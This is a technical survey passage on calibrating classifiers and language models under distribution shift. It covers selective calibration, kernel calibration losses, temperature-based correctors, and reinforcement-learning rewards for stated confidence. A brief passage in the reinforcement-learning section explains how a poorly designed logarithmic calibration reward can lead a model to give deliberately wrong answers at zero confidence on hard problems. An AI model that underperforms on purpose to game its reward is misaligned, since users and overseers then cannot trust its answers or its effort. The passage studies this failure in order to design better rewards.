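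For two classes, let $f(X)$ be the classifier's stated probability that the label $Y$ is 1, and let $g(X)$ be 1 when the selector accepts the input and 0 when it rejects it. The pair is selectively calibrated if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p,\; g(X) = 1) = p$$

for every $p$ that occurs among the accepted inputs. With more classes, the same condition applies to the confidence in the predicted class. The system can still name the most likely class for a rejected input, as long as it warns that the confidence is unreliable.

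Fisch and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple case in which the stated probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. For 80% of the inputs they are exactly right, but for the other 20% the true probability is 0.2 higher, capped at 1. The cap lowers the average gap in this group to 0.18, so the overall calibration error is 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036. A selector that rejects the whole group reduces the error to zero and still accepts 80% of the inputs.

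Rejecting the same number of inputs by confidence hardly reduces the calibration error, which is 0.035 on the remaining inputs. The least confident 20% are those with predicted probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a fifth of them belong to the miscalibrated group, the same share as among the other inputs.

The method therefore works only if something about an input indicates that the classifier is miscalibrated on it. Fisch and colleagues prove that, for any classifier and any required coverage, there is a selector that does not increase the calibration error. But their proof uses the true gap between confidence and accuracy at every confidence level, which a real selector has to learn from examples.

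### A calibration loss without bins

Expected calibration error (ECE) is awkward to minimize directly, because a tiny change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin and make the error jump. Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*, avoid bins by comparing predictions in pairs. Let $r_i$ be the confidence of prediction $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Their *maximum mean calibration error* (MMCE) is

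$$\text{MMCE} = \Bigl(\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-r_i)(c_j-r_j)\,k(r_i,r_j)\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

The *kernel* $k$ measures how similar two confidences are. A typical choice is $k = \exp(-|r_i-r_j|/0.2)$, which is 1 for equal confidences, 0.37 for confidences 0.2 apart and 0.08 for those 0.5 apart. The kernel thus groups predictions with similar confidence softly, without bin edges.

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions at 90% confidence. If nine are right, each of those has an error $c_i - r_i$ of 0.1, and the wrong one has an error of −0.9. The errors sum to zero, so MMCE is zero, as it should be for a calibrated classifier. If only six are right, the errors average −0.3 and MMCE is 0.3, the gap between confidence and accuracy.

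Kumar and colleagues add MMCE to the ordinary loss while training a classifier. *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference* (Huang, Park and Simeone, 2024) uses a weighted version of this penalty on CIFAR-100. The penalty lowered ECE on clean images by more than 20% for an ordinary network and by half for a Bayesian one, which averages predictions over many plausible sets of weights. *Calibration by Distribution Matching* (Marx, Zalouk and Ermon, 2023) extends the approach to a family of kernel measures that also covers regression.

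### The selector's loss

Fisch and colleagues adapt MMCE so that only accepted predictions count. During training, the selector gives each input a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 instead of a firm yes or no. They minimize

$$\Bigl(\frac{\lambda_1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-r_i)^2(c_j-r_j)^2\,s_i s_j\,k(r_i,r_j)\Bigr)^{1/2} - \frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_i \log s_i.$$

The selector can reduce the first term by giving low scores to predictions with large errors. The second term keeps the selector from giving every input a score near zero.

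Squaring the errors makes this loss easier to compute, but positive and negative errors no longer cancel, so even calibrated predictions have a nonzero loss. The mean squared error is 0.09 for predictions with 90% confidence and 90% accuracy, and 0.24 for those with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy. Minimizing this loss therefore pushes the selector somewhat toward rejecting uncertain predictions, even when their confidence is accurate.

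When predictions are underconfident, the loss can work against selective calibration. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of predictions at 70% confidence, one right 70% of the time and the other 99%. A selectively calibrated system should keep the first group and reject the second, even though this lowers accuracy. But the mean squared error is 0.21 for the first group and only 0.09 for the second, so the loss favours the opposite choice. The loss works as intended for overconfidence, which is the more common fault under shift. Predictions at 90% confidence that are right only 60% of the time have a mean squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.09 for calibrated predictions at the same confidence.

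### Setting the coverage

After training, Fisch and colleagues use a threshold to turn the scores into decisions. To accept 80% of inputs, they score a set of unlabelled inputs and set the threshold so that 80% of them pass. The same selector works at any level of coverage without retraining.

If the $m$ unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution as the test data, the probability that coverage falls short of the target by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. For example, with 1,000 inputs, the probability of falling more than 5 percentage points short is at most 0.7%.

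### Training on the worst perturbed samples

A selector that has seen only clean data may not recognize miscalibration under shift. Fisch and colleagues therefore simulate many shifts during training:

1. Draw 32 perturbations at random. For images, each is a random combination of AugMix operations.
2. Apply each perturbation to a whole sample of 1,024 examples, and run the fixed classifier on the results.
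3. In each perturbed sample, accept the required share of examples with the highest selector scores and compute the calibration error on them.
4. Rank the 32 samples by this error.
5. Update the selector on the four worst samples and ignore the others.

This procedure combines group DRO, using perturbed samples as the groups, with ordered SGD, which updates only on the highest-ranked part of a batch. It ranks whole samples because a single example has no calibration error. A wrong prediction at 80% confidence may be one of the 20% of such predictions that are expected to be wrong. Ranking samples should also make the method less sensitive to wrong labels, since every sample contains roughly the same share of them.

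Selecting hard examples for training can make a classifier underconfident. Training only the selector avoids this because the classifier's probabilities stay the same. The emphasis on hard examples can then only lead the selector to reject the wrong inputs.

The selector is a three-layer network with 64 units per layer. Its inputs are the classifier's confidence, the predicted class, the probabilities of all classes and four measures of how unusual the image's features are compared with those of the training data; it does not receive the image itself. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Fisch and colleagues left out the predicted class and the full set of probabilities.

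### Results on corrupted images

Fisch and colleagues tested the method with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. They first applied temperature scaling to both classifiers on clean images. They trained five selectors for each task and tested each on five resampled versions of the test data. Their main measure is the area under the curve of RMS calibration error against coverage, from 5% to 100%.

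The selector had a lower calibration error than every alternative, including rejecting images by confidence or by standard outlier scores. Some outlier scores made calibration worse than accepting every image. On CIFAR-10-C, the selector improved calibration for all 15 corruptions, most clearly for those that harmed calibration most, such as Gaussian noise. On ImageNet-C, it also improved calibration for every corruption tested, while rejecting by confidence sometimes made calibration worse.

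If rejection by confidence left an RMS calibration error of 10%, a reduction of 18% to 25% would lower it to about 8%. The reduction is averaged over coverage levels, with 10% coverage weighted the same as 90%, although few users would want a system that answers only a tenth of the time. Fisch and colleagues do report improvements at every level of coverage over accepting all inputs.

They describe the test corruptions as absent from the selector's training, but the two overlap slightly because the training operations include changes in contrast, which is also one of the CIFAR-10-C corruptions.

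### Which patients confidence-based rejection leaves out

In the third test, the classifier estimates from a CT scan whether a patient will develop lung cancer within six years. Fisch and colleagues trained the selector on 6,282 scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, which involved 33 hospitals. Each perturbation gave the hospitals random weights and resampled the data accordingly, without altering the scans, to imitate a change in the mix of patients and scanners.

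Fisch and colleagues then tested the selector on 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, whose patients had different demographics and types of scan. The selector again had the lowest calibration error, but the results varied more than on the image benchmarks because there was less data. Reweighting 33 hospitals also produces weaker shifts than AugMix does. The labels add uncertainty because some patients lacked six years of follow-up, and they counted everyone without a documented diagnosis as free of cancer.

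Confidence-based rejection left out a disproportionate number of the patients who developed cancer. Most patients have a low risk, so the most confident predictions are those of almost no risk. For a patient with an estimated risk of 2%, the confidence in "no cancer" is 98%, while for a patient with a risk of 30% it is only 70%. A rule that rejects low-confidence predictions therefore withholds the second patient's estimate first, although it is the more useful one.

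The trained selector accepted patients across the whole range of estimated risks, in proportions much closer to those of the full group. At 90% coverage, it also rejected relatively fewer of the patients who developed cancer. So, at least on these data, using squared errors in the loss did not make the selector another rule that keeps only confident predictions.

### Random perturbations brought most of the gain

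On CIFAR-10-C, Fisch and colleagues trained versions of the selector without some parts of the method:

| Training data for the selector | Effect on calibration error under corruption |
|---|---|
| Clean images only | moderate improvement |
| Different perturbations mixed within a sample | much larger improvement |
| One perturbation for each whole sample | small further improvement |
| The same, updating only on the worst 4 of 32 samples | small further improvement |

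The experiment gives little evidence that a selector needs to learn from the worst perturbations. Random perturbations already include severe ones, and badly calibrated samples probably have larger losses, so they may dominate the average loss even when it includes every sample. Similarly, most of AugMax's accuracy improvement came from random blends.

A selector can also help a classifier that was trained on perturbed images. Fisch and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with AugMix and fitted its temperature on AugMix images. This lowered its calibration error on corrupted images, and adding a selector trained with the same kind of perturbations lowered it substantially further. Training the classifier on random perturbations therefore leaves some miscalibration that a selector can detect.

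### Limits in practical use

People have to design the perturbations by hand for each task. AugMix suits ordinary photographs, but it does not apply to text and may not suit other kinds of image. If the simulated shifts leave out a change that occurs in use, the selector may not detect the miscalibration it causes.

Fisch and colleagues also set the thresholds on unlabeled test data. A hospital that installs the system could do this only after collecting enough of its own scans. A threshold from the test data also fixes the share of inputs the system accepts, so at 80% coverage it accepts 80% of the images even if the classifier is badly calibrated on nearly all of them. A threshold from clean data would let coverage fall in such cases, but nobody could know in advance how many inputs would get an answer.

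A classifier can be well calibrated over all accepted inputs but miscalibrated within groups, such as women and men, if the groups' errors cancel out. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) studies the classification of clinical conditions and measures calibration error for each class, which reveals some of these errors.

### Rejecting inputs and correcting confidence together

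A selector cannot repair a classifier that is overconfident on every input, because no group of accepted inputs would be calibrated. Zollo and colleagues therefore train the selector together with a corrector, such as temperature scaling. They prove that the two together can succeed where each alone fails. In their example, most inputs need the same temperature, but on a group of outliers the classifier's scores favour the wrong class. One temperature cannot suit both groups, but if the selector rejects the outliers, the right temperature for the other inputs removes all the calibration error.

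They tested this on two shifts. In RxRx1, a network sorts microscope images of cells by genetic treatment, and the images come from different laboratory runs. On CIFAR-100-C, they used CLIP without training it on the task. The table gives averages in percent. For methods that reject inputs, the averages are over coverage levels from 50% to 100%.

| Method | RxRx1 ECE | RxRx1 accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy |
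|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, accept everything | 30.8 | 27.4 | 7.1 | 43.8 |
| Temperature scaling, accept everything | 5.5 | 27.4 | 4.1 | 43.8 |
| Temperature scaling, then reject by confidence | 7.1 | 35.3 | 4.8 | 55.3 |
| Temperature scaling, then selector with the kernel loss | 3.6 | 21.8 | 3.0 | 50.3 |
| Temperature and selector trained together, logarithmic loss | 3.9 | 21.8 | 2.6 | 50.0 |

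Temperature scaling accounted for most of the improvement, and the selector reduced the remaining error by about a quarter to a third. Zollo and colleagues conclude that selection alone, as Fisch and colleagues proposed it, is not enough. But Fisch and colleagues had already applied temperature scaling to their image classifiers, so their method is closest to the fourth row of the table. Training both parts together improved on that row's results for CIFAR-100-C but not for RxRx1.

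Rejecting low-confidence predictions raised accuracy in both tests but made calibration worse than with temperature scaling alone. On RxRx1, the trained selectors instead rejected many of the more confident and more accurate predictions. The squared errors in the kernel loss may explain this, since they are largest for predictions near 50% confidence and small for predictions near zero. A classifier that is right only about a quarter of the time makes many low-confidence predictions. The loss favors keeping these predictions, which may be well calibrated but are nearly always wrong.

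Zollo and colleagues also found the logarithmic coverage term unstable and sensitive to its weight. They replaced it with the squared difference between desired and actual coverage, which made training reliable.

High reliability can require rejecting many inputs. Huang and colleagues trained a Bayesian network with a calibration penalty, taught it to be unsure about unfamiliar images, and then added a selector. The resulting system outperformed a similar one without the penalty on accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar images, but only when it rejected more than about half of the ordinary CIFAR-100 test images.

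Work from 2026 gives further reasons not to rely on confidence when deciding which inputs to reject. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that favouring confident inputs may increase overconfidence among the accepted ones. In the satellite-image tests of *Beyond Accuracy*, confidence helped separate right predictions from wrong ones on clean images, but not reliably under shift. Many errors were confident, so passing low-confidence predictions to a person would not have caught them. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) argues that a threshold can smoothly control how often a model abstains without responding properly when the video lacks the evidence for an answer.

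### Correcting confidence with perturbed or harder data

Perturbed data can also help to correct the classifier's confidence, so that it can answer every input. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, use labelled *surrogate calibration sets* that imitate an unlabelled test set:

1. Take held-out images and make five more copies of the set, pixelated with increasing severity.
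2. Fit a temperature on each of the six sets.
3. Compute the classifier's mean confidence on the unlabelled test images.
4. Use the temperature from the surrogate set with the closest mean confidence.

A simpler version fits one temperature on all six sets together and needs no test images. The table gives ECE in percent. ImageNet-V2 contains newer photographs of the ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. Office-Home contains images of everyday objects in four visual styles, and its figures are averages over 12 shifts from one style to another.

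| Correction | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 22.3 | 14.0 |
| Temperature from clean images | 4.8 | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| Closest surrogate set | 4.4 | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| All surrogate sets together | 4.7 | 15.9 | 12.5 |

Choosing the closest set worked well on sketches, although pixelated photographs look nothing like drawings. On Office-Home, it was slightly worse than no correction. The method assumes two sets with the same mean confidence also need the same temperature. This assumption fails if one kind of shift lowers accuracy more than another without lowering confidence more.

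The *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble* (ACE) needs no perturbed images. Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, fit one corrector on ordinary held-out data and another on a harder selection from the same data, with ten wrong predictions for every right one. They then blend the two corrected sets of scores. The weight of the ordinary corrector is

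$$\alpha = \frac{\text{mean confidence on the test data}}{\text{mean confidence on the ordinary held-out data}}.$$

Suppose the ordinary corrector has a temperature of 1.25 and the one for hard data has a temperature of 10, so they multiply the scores by 0.8 and 0.1. If mean confidence is 80% on the held-out data and 60% on the test data, $\alpha$ is 0.75. The blend multiplies the scores by 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625, equivalent to a temperature of 1.6. On clean test data, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the blend is almost the same as the ordinary corrector.

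This method selects hard examples, but they affect only the correction, by an amount that depends on the test data. It therefore avoids the underconfidence on clean data that training on hard examples can cause. The table compares it with fitting the corrector on held-out images with added noise. All three rows use a flexible corrector called Spline on a ResNet-152, and the figures are ECE in percent.

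| Data for the corrector | ImageNet-V2, standard version | ImageNet-V2, easiest version | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 4.5 | 1.3 | 19.6 | 13.1 |
| Images with added noise | 5.4 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| ACE | 2.8 | 1.1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Noisy images made the corrector better on large shifts but much worse on the easiest ImageNet-V2 images. ACE improved calibration on all four sets and hardly changed the ECE on the ordinary ImageNet test images. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, ACE reduced a ResNet-50's ECE to 4.8%, from 11.5% with Spline alone.

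ACE depends on confidence falling when the data get harder. On photographs that other researchers collected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, ACE lowered the ECE only from 45.4% to 31.1%. Zou and colleagues warn that confidence may also be a poor measure of shift under adversarial attacks. Because ACE applies a single correction to the whole test set, it cannot separate reliable inputs from unreliable ones, which is what the selector is meant to do.

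Later methods estimate a separate temperature for each input. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes several that learn these temperatures from altered held-out images or other known kinds of data. But more elaborate correctors do not always help. Hekler and colleagues found that the differences between flexible correctors and temperature scaling shrank as corruptions grew more severe. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues found that methods designed for shift did not necessarily improve much on simpler ones, and that the most robust correctors were fitted on data that included a small number of images unrelated to the task.

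## Tests of training choices on natural shifts and language models

Several results from corrupted images also hold for natural shifts. Pretraining, ensembles and generally lower confidence reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) under these shifts, though often with somewhat worse results on unshifted data. But the broadest study of natural shifts did not test worst-case training or AugMix. In language models, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers left one model almost 100% confident in all its answers, whether or not the questions resembled its training data.

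### Eight image tasks with natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues compared training losses and correctors on eight tasks:

| Task | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 and Entity30: photographs in 17 and 30 classes | some subgroups of each class | other subgroups of the same classes |
| iCam: 182 classes of wildlife photographs | some locations | other locations |
| DomainNet: 345 kinds of object | photographs | drawings, paintings, clip art and infographics |
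| CameLyon: tissue images | three hospitals | two hospitals with different staining |
| CXR: disease on chest X-rays | one collection | another collection, with other scanners and patients |
| RETINA: diabetic eye disease | images from the US | images from France and India |
| EMBED: breast density on mammograms | one type of scanner | other types of scanner |

They trained six network designs from scratch and fine-tuned *foundation models*, large networks that other groups had already trained on broad data. In total, they trained 420 models with five losses: the ordinary loss, label smoothing, entropy regularization, a combination of these two, and focal loss.

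The comparison did not include AugMix, mixup, adversarial training or distributionally robust optimization (DRO). The closest method it included was focal loss, which gives hard examples more weight. Evidence on how training on hard or perturbed examples affects calibration under natural shifts is therefore limited to smaller tests, such as CVaR and group DRO on photographs with new backgrounds, AugMix on ImageNet-R and the selector on lung scans.

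### Entropy regularization with label smoothing

*Entropy regularization* rewards the network for spreading its probabilities over the classes. If $\tilde{y}_k$ is the smoothed label for class $k$ and $p_k$ the predicted probability, the combined loss is

$$L = -\sum_k \tilde{y}_k \log p_k + \alpha \sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

Roschewitz and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and the smoothing to 5% for all tasks, because nobody could tune them on shifted data in advance. Without correction after training, the combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six, while each technique alone was less consistent. On Living17 and Entity30, the combination halved ECE relative to ordinary training.

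The formula helps explain why the combination matters. Suppose a network with 30 classes fits every training label. Its loss is lowest at a confidence of about 99.9% with entropy regularization alone and 95.2% with label smoothing alone, but at about 90% with both. Entropy regularization has little effect when the label is 100%, but much more when smoothing reduces the benefit of high confidence.

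Much of the benefit may therefore come from lowering confidence on all inputs, which offsets the overconfidence that shift causes. Two other results fit this explanation. The combination often worsened calibration on unshifted data, at least for fine-tuned models and ensembles. Once the researchers applied a corrector, no special loss, including focal loss, consistently beat ordinary training.

### Correctors that see unrelated images

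The correctors with the lowest calibration error under shift had also seen images unrelated to the task. For temperature scaling, the procedure is simple:

1. Take the usual held-out images with their labels.
2. Add about a tenth as many photographs of textures, such as fabric or bark, and label each one as equally likely to belong to every class.
3. Fit one temperature on the combined set.

Suppose a two-class network's scores differ by 3 on every image, and it classifies 95% of the held-out images correctly. The best temperature is 1.02. If its scores also differ by 3 on the textures, adding them to the held-out images raises the temperature to 1.30 and lowers confidence to 91% on all images. That is 4 points too low on unshifted data, but it matches accuracy if a shift reduces accuracy to 91%.

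On five of the eight tasks, better calibration under shift again tended to come with worse calibration on unshifted data, especially for correctors whose training data included textures. The textures helped even on medical tasks, where they look nothing like the test images. Roschewitz and colleagues also tested an energy-based corrector that calculates a separate temperature for each image. It was no better than a single temperature when both were fitted with textures. Another method, which adjusts the temperature according to how far an image's features lie from those of known images, clearly helped on mammograms, made little difference on three tasks and sometimes worsened calibration on tissue images.

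### Pretraining and ensembles

Roschewitz and colleagues found that, whichever method they used to correct calibration, fine-tuned foundation models had much lower calibration errors under shift than networks trained from scratch. They also compared a vision transformer trained from scratch with a pretrained one of the same size to separate the effects of pretraining and size. The pretrained network was better calibrated, and larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones. This supports the view that much of the good calibration of recent image networks on corrupted photographs comes from pretraining.

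Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than their members. Scaling each member's temperature before averaging worked better under shift, while scaling after averaging worked better on unshifted data. Training with textures often made the ensembles worse calibrated, although it had helped single networks. Combining textures with ensembling may lower confidence too much, as combining mixup with ensembling did.

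### Satellite images under cloud

Pretraining on images from the same field does not guarantee calibration under shift. The satellite-image study *Beyond Accuracy* compared eight encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images with seven pretrained on ordinary photographs. The study kept the encoders, which turn images into features, fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top. The table gives the mean ECE over four classification data sets. The artificial shifts imitate cloud, sensor noise and satellite motion, each at five severities.

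| Pretraining | Clean | Cloud, severity 3 | Cloud, severity 5 | Noise, severity 3 | Motion blur, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

Nearly all the classifiers became overconfident. Average accuracy across encoders fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at cloud severity 3 and 15% at severity 5. The encoders with the lowest ECE on clean images often did not have the lowest ECE under cloud. At severity 3, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07 (1 would mean the same order).

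Temperature scaling on clean images did not help. At cloud severity 3, it changed the satellite encoders' ECE from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles of five classifiers lowered ECE to about 0.36, but the effect varied widely. At severity 5, an ensemble lowered ECE by 0.18 for one encoder and raised it by 0.03 for another. These ensembles may also help less than usual ones, because their members share one encoder and therefore use the same features. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about the classifier itself, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

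The satellite encoders' features changed less under corruption than those of the other encoders. They scored 0.82, compared with 0.61 for the others, on a scale where 1 means the images keep the same arrangement in feature space. If the features hardly change, the classifier's confidence is unlikely to fall much, as with the unresponsive feature norms in ordinary networks. But one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had fairly rigid features and made the fewest confident errors on strongly altered images, so rigid features are not enough on their own to cause such errors.

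Perturbed training images may explain part of the difference. Pretraining on ordinary photographs often includes blur and colour changes, while many satellite encoders learn mainly from cropped, flipped or partly hidden images. The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture, size and training method, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the perturbations.

A shift in the links between examples can also affect confidence. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) analyses networks that classify the nodes of a graph by combining information from their neighbours. If neighbours belong to the same class less often than in training, the network can become overconfident. In the paper's simplified model, a single temperature corrects the overconfidence exactly, but finding it requires an estimate of accuracy on the new graph, and existing estimates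 were unreliable on five real graphs.

### Early Uncertainty Anchored Calibration

Long training can add much more confidence than accuracy. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on the science questions of SciQ. Between an early and a late stage, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4%, but ECE rose from 2.8% to 6.3%. Their method, Early Uncertainty Anchored Calibration (EUA-Cal), uses the early model to restrain the later one:

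1. Train with the ordinary loss and keep a copy of the model from the point where it is well calibrated on validation data. For CIFAR, this is after 60 of 200 passes through the training data.
2. Record the copy's predicted probabilities $p^{\text{early}}$ for every training example.
3. Average the copy's features for each class, giving more weight to examples whose correct class it finds likely. These averages are the class *prototypes*.
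4. Compare each example's features with the prototypes, and turn the similarities into a second set of probabilities $q$.
5. Train the model with the loss

$$L = \text{CE}(y,p) + \alpha\,\text{KL}(p^{\text{early}}\,\|\,p) + \beta\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $\text{CE}$ is the ordinary loss and both weights lie between 0.1 and 0.3.

This is equivalent to training on a softer label for each example, $(y+\alpha p^{\text{early}}+\beta q)/(1+\alpha+\beta)$. With both weights at 0.2, the label gives the correct class 90% if its early probabilities were 0.60 and 0.70, and 99% if they were 0.98 and 0.95. The method resembles AR-AdaLS, except that it identifies difficult examples from early predictions instead of attacks.

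On clean images, EUA-Cal cut a ResNet-50's ECE from 3.4% to 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.2% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, its ECE was lower than that of most competing methods at every severity. When a later, more accurate copy replaced the early one, ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images was higher, at 6.2%.

### Language models fine-tuned on one set of questions

Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on three other multiple-choice sets. ARC-Challenge has harder science questions, and CommonsenseQA has questions about everyday situations. The table gives ECE in percent. CSAM is the variant of sharpness-aware minimization. The evidential method makes the model output an amount of evidence for each answer and suppresses evidence that seems spurious.

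| Fine-tuning method | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 25.4 |
| Label smoothing | 3.8 | 18.7 | 5.0 | 21.8 |
| Focal loss | 4.3 | 16.3 | 5.5 | 19.5 |
| Mixup | 6.2 | 17.9 | 6.1 | 23.8 |
| CSAM | 5.1 | 20.8 | 7.2 | 25.3 |
| Evidential | 2.5 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 16.1 |
| EUA-Cal | 1.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, confidence hardly changed under the shift. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 99% on ARC-Easy and 98% on CommonsenseQA, while its accuracy fell from 93% to 72%. By the same calculation, confidence with EUA-Cal fell from about 94% to 86%, and accuracy fell about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. Confidence therefore fell more with EUA-Cal, but still less than accuracy did. EUA-Cal also lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 2 points.

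CSAM is the only method in the table that trains against a worst-case change to the model's weights, one that is small but damaging. It improved calibration on ARC-Easy but worsened it on ARC-Challenge and, slightly, on SciQ. Its success on corrupted ImageNet photographs did not carry over to this test. The comparison does not include temperature scaling.

Temperature scaling did help in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), which studies models after training on human preferences between answers. For a Llama model, it lowered ECE from 19.5% to 11.3% on familiar questions and from 12.1% to 6.8% on unfamiliar ones. A fine-tuning method designed for calibration achieved 2.4% and 6.9%, respectively. But the original model answered 78% of the unfamiliar questions correctly, compared with 62% of the familiar ones, so this test provides little evidence about shifts that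 make a model less accurate.

Calibration after fine-tuning may also depend on the model's prior knowledge, which *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) identifies as a cause of poor calibration. The paper's method, which accounts for this knowledge, had the best ECE overall when Llama3-8B was fine-tuned on one set of science questions and tested on others, including questions on business, culture, history and psychology.

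### Reinforcement learning and stated confidence

Reinforcement learning lets a language model try to solve problems and rewards it for success. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model loses nothing by stating a wrong answer with full confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a reward that also depends on the stated confidence $q$:

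$$R = c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one costs 0.64. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs. They then tested the model on more HotpotQA questions and on six other data sets covering general knowledge, common sense, science and mathematics. All results are percentages.

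| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| The same, with a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0 | 7 | 53.9 | 24 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |

Rewarding only right answers made the model more confident, even on HotpotQA, where its calibration seems to improve. Its accuracy and ECE add up to 100% on HotpotQA and on the other sets, so it must have stated a confidence close to 100% nearly every time. For the untrained model, the sums are about 93%. ECE fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the other sets, ECE rose because confidence increased while accuracy barely changed.

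The calibration reward removed most of the miscalibration on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, it halved the original ECE to 21%, which is still large. *RL-ARC* (2026) likewise reports that earlier calibration rewards leave models too confident in wrong answers on unfamiliar benchmarks.

### How the reward treats hard problems

A badly designed calibration reward can teach a model to give up on hard problems. Damani and colleagues point out that a logarithmic penalty for misjudged confidence can do this. An answer with a 50% chance of being right receives an average reward of −0.19 when the model states 50% confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence receives 0. At an 80% chance, an honest attempt receives 0.30 on average, so attempting the problem is the better choice. Similarly, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence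 calibration* (2026) found that poorly designed rewards reduced accuracy mainly on harder questions.

The usual training algorithm, GRPO, also affects how much hard problems count. It samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If only correct answers are rewarded, a question that the model always or never solves has no influence on training. A question it solves 10% of the time has 60% as much influence as one it solves half the time, compared with 36% without the division. GRPO therefore gives hard but solvable problems extra weight even if nobody selects them.

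The same division can make forecasts overconfident. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this for outcomes that involve chance, such as biological experiments, and removing the division restored calibration. A simple case shows how it happens. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of occurring, and the model's forecasts in a group lie close to some value $q$. With a squared-error reward, the average push on the forecast is proportional to

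$$0.8\,(1-q)-0.2\,q = 0.8-q,$$

so the forecast settles at 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the upward push when the event occurs as strong as the downward push when it does not. The average push is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 whatever the forecast, which drives it towards 100%. With more than two outcomes, *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

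Some researchers deliberately select hard problems. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on 30,000 mathematics problems that a Llama model solves at most 70% of the time, so that there are enough wrong answers for the models to learn about confidence. It also tests the trained models on general knowledge and science. None of these experiments includes a second model trained on a random sample of problems, which would be needed to test the effect of selecting hard ones.

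### Models that rarely state low confidence

Even with a good calibration reward, reinforcement learning cannot teach a model to use confidence levels that it never produces during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three recent models before reinforcement learning. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly had high confidence.

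They then trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with the reward that Damani and colleagues proposed. ECE fell, but confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. On MinervaMath, accuracy was 39.1% lower than on the easier Math500, while mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

This happens because the model learns from its own attempts, so the training signal for a confidence level is proportional to how often the model states it. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model says "95%" in 99 of 100 attempts and "30%" in the other. The better estimate, 30%, then gets about a twenty-fifth of the training signal it would get if the model stated both equally often.

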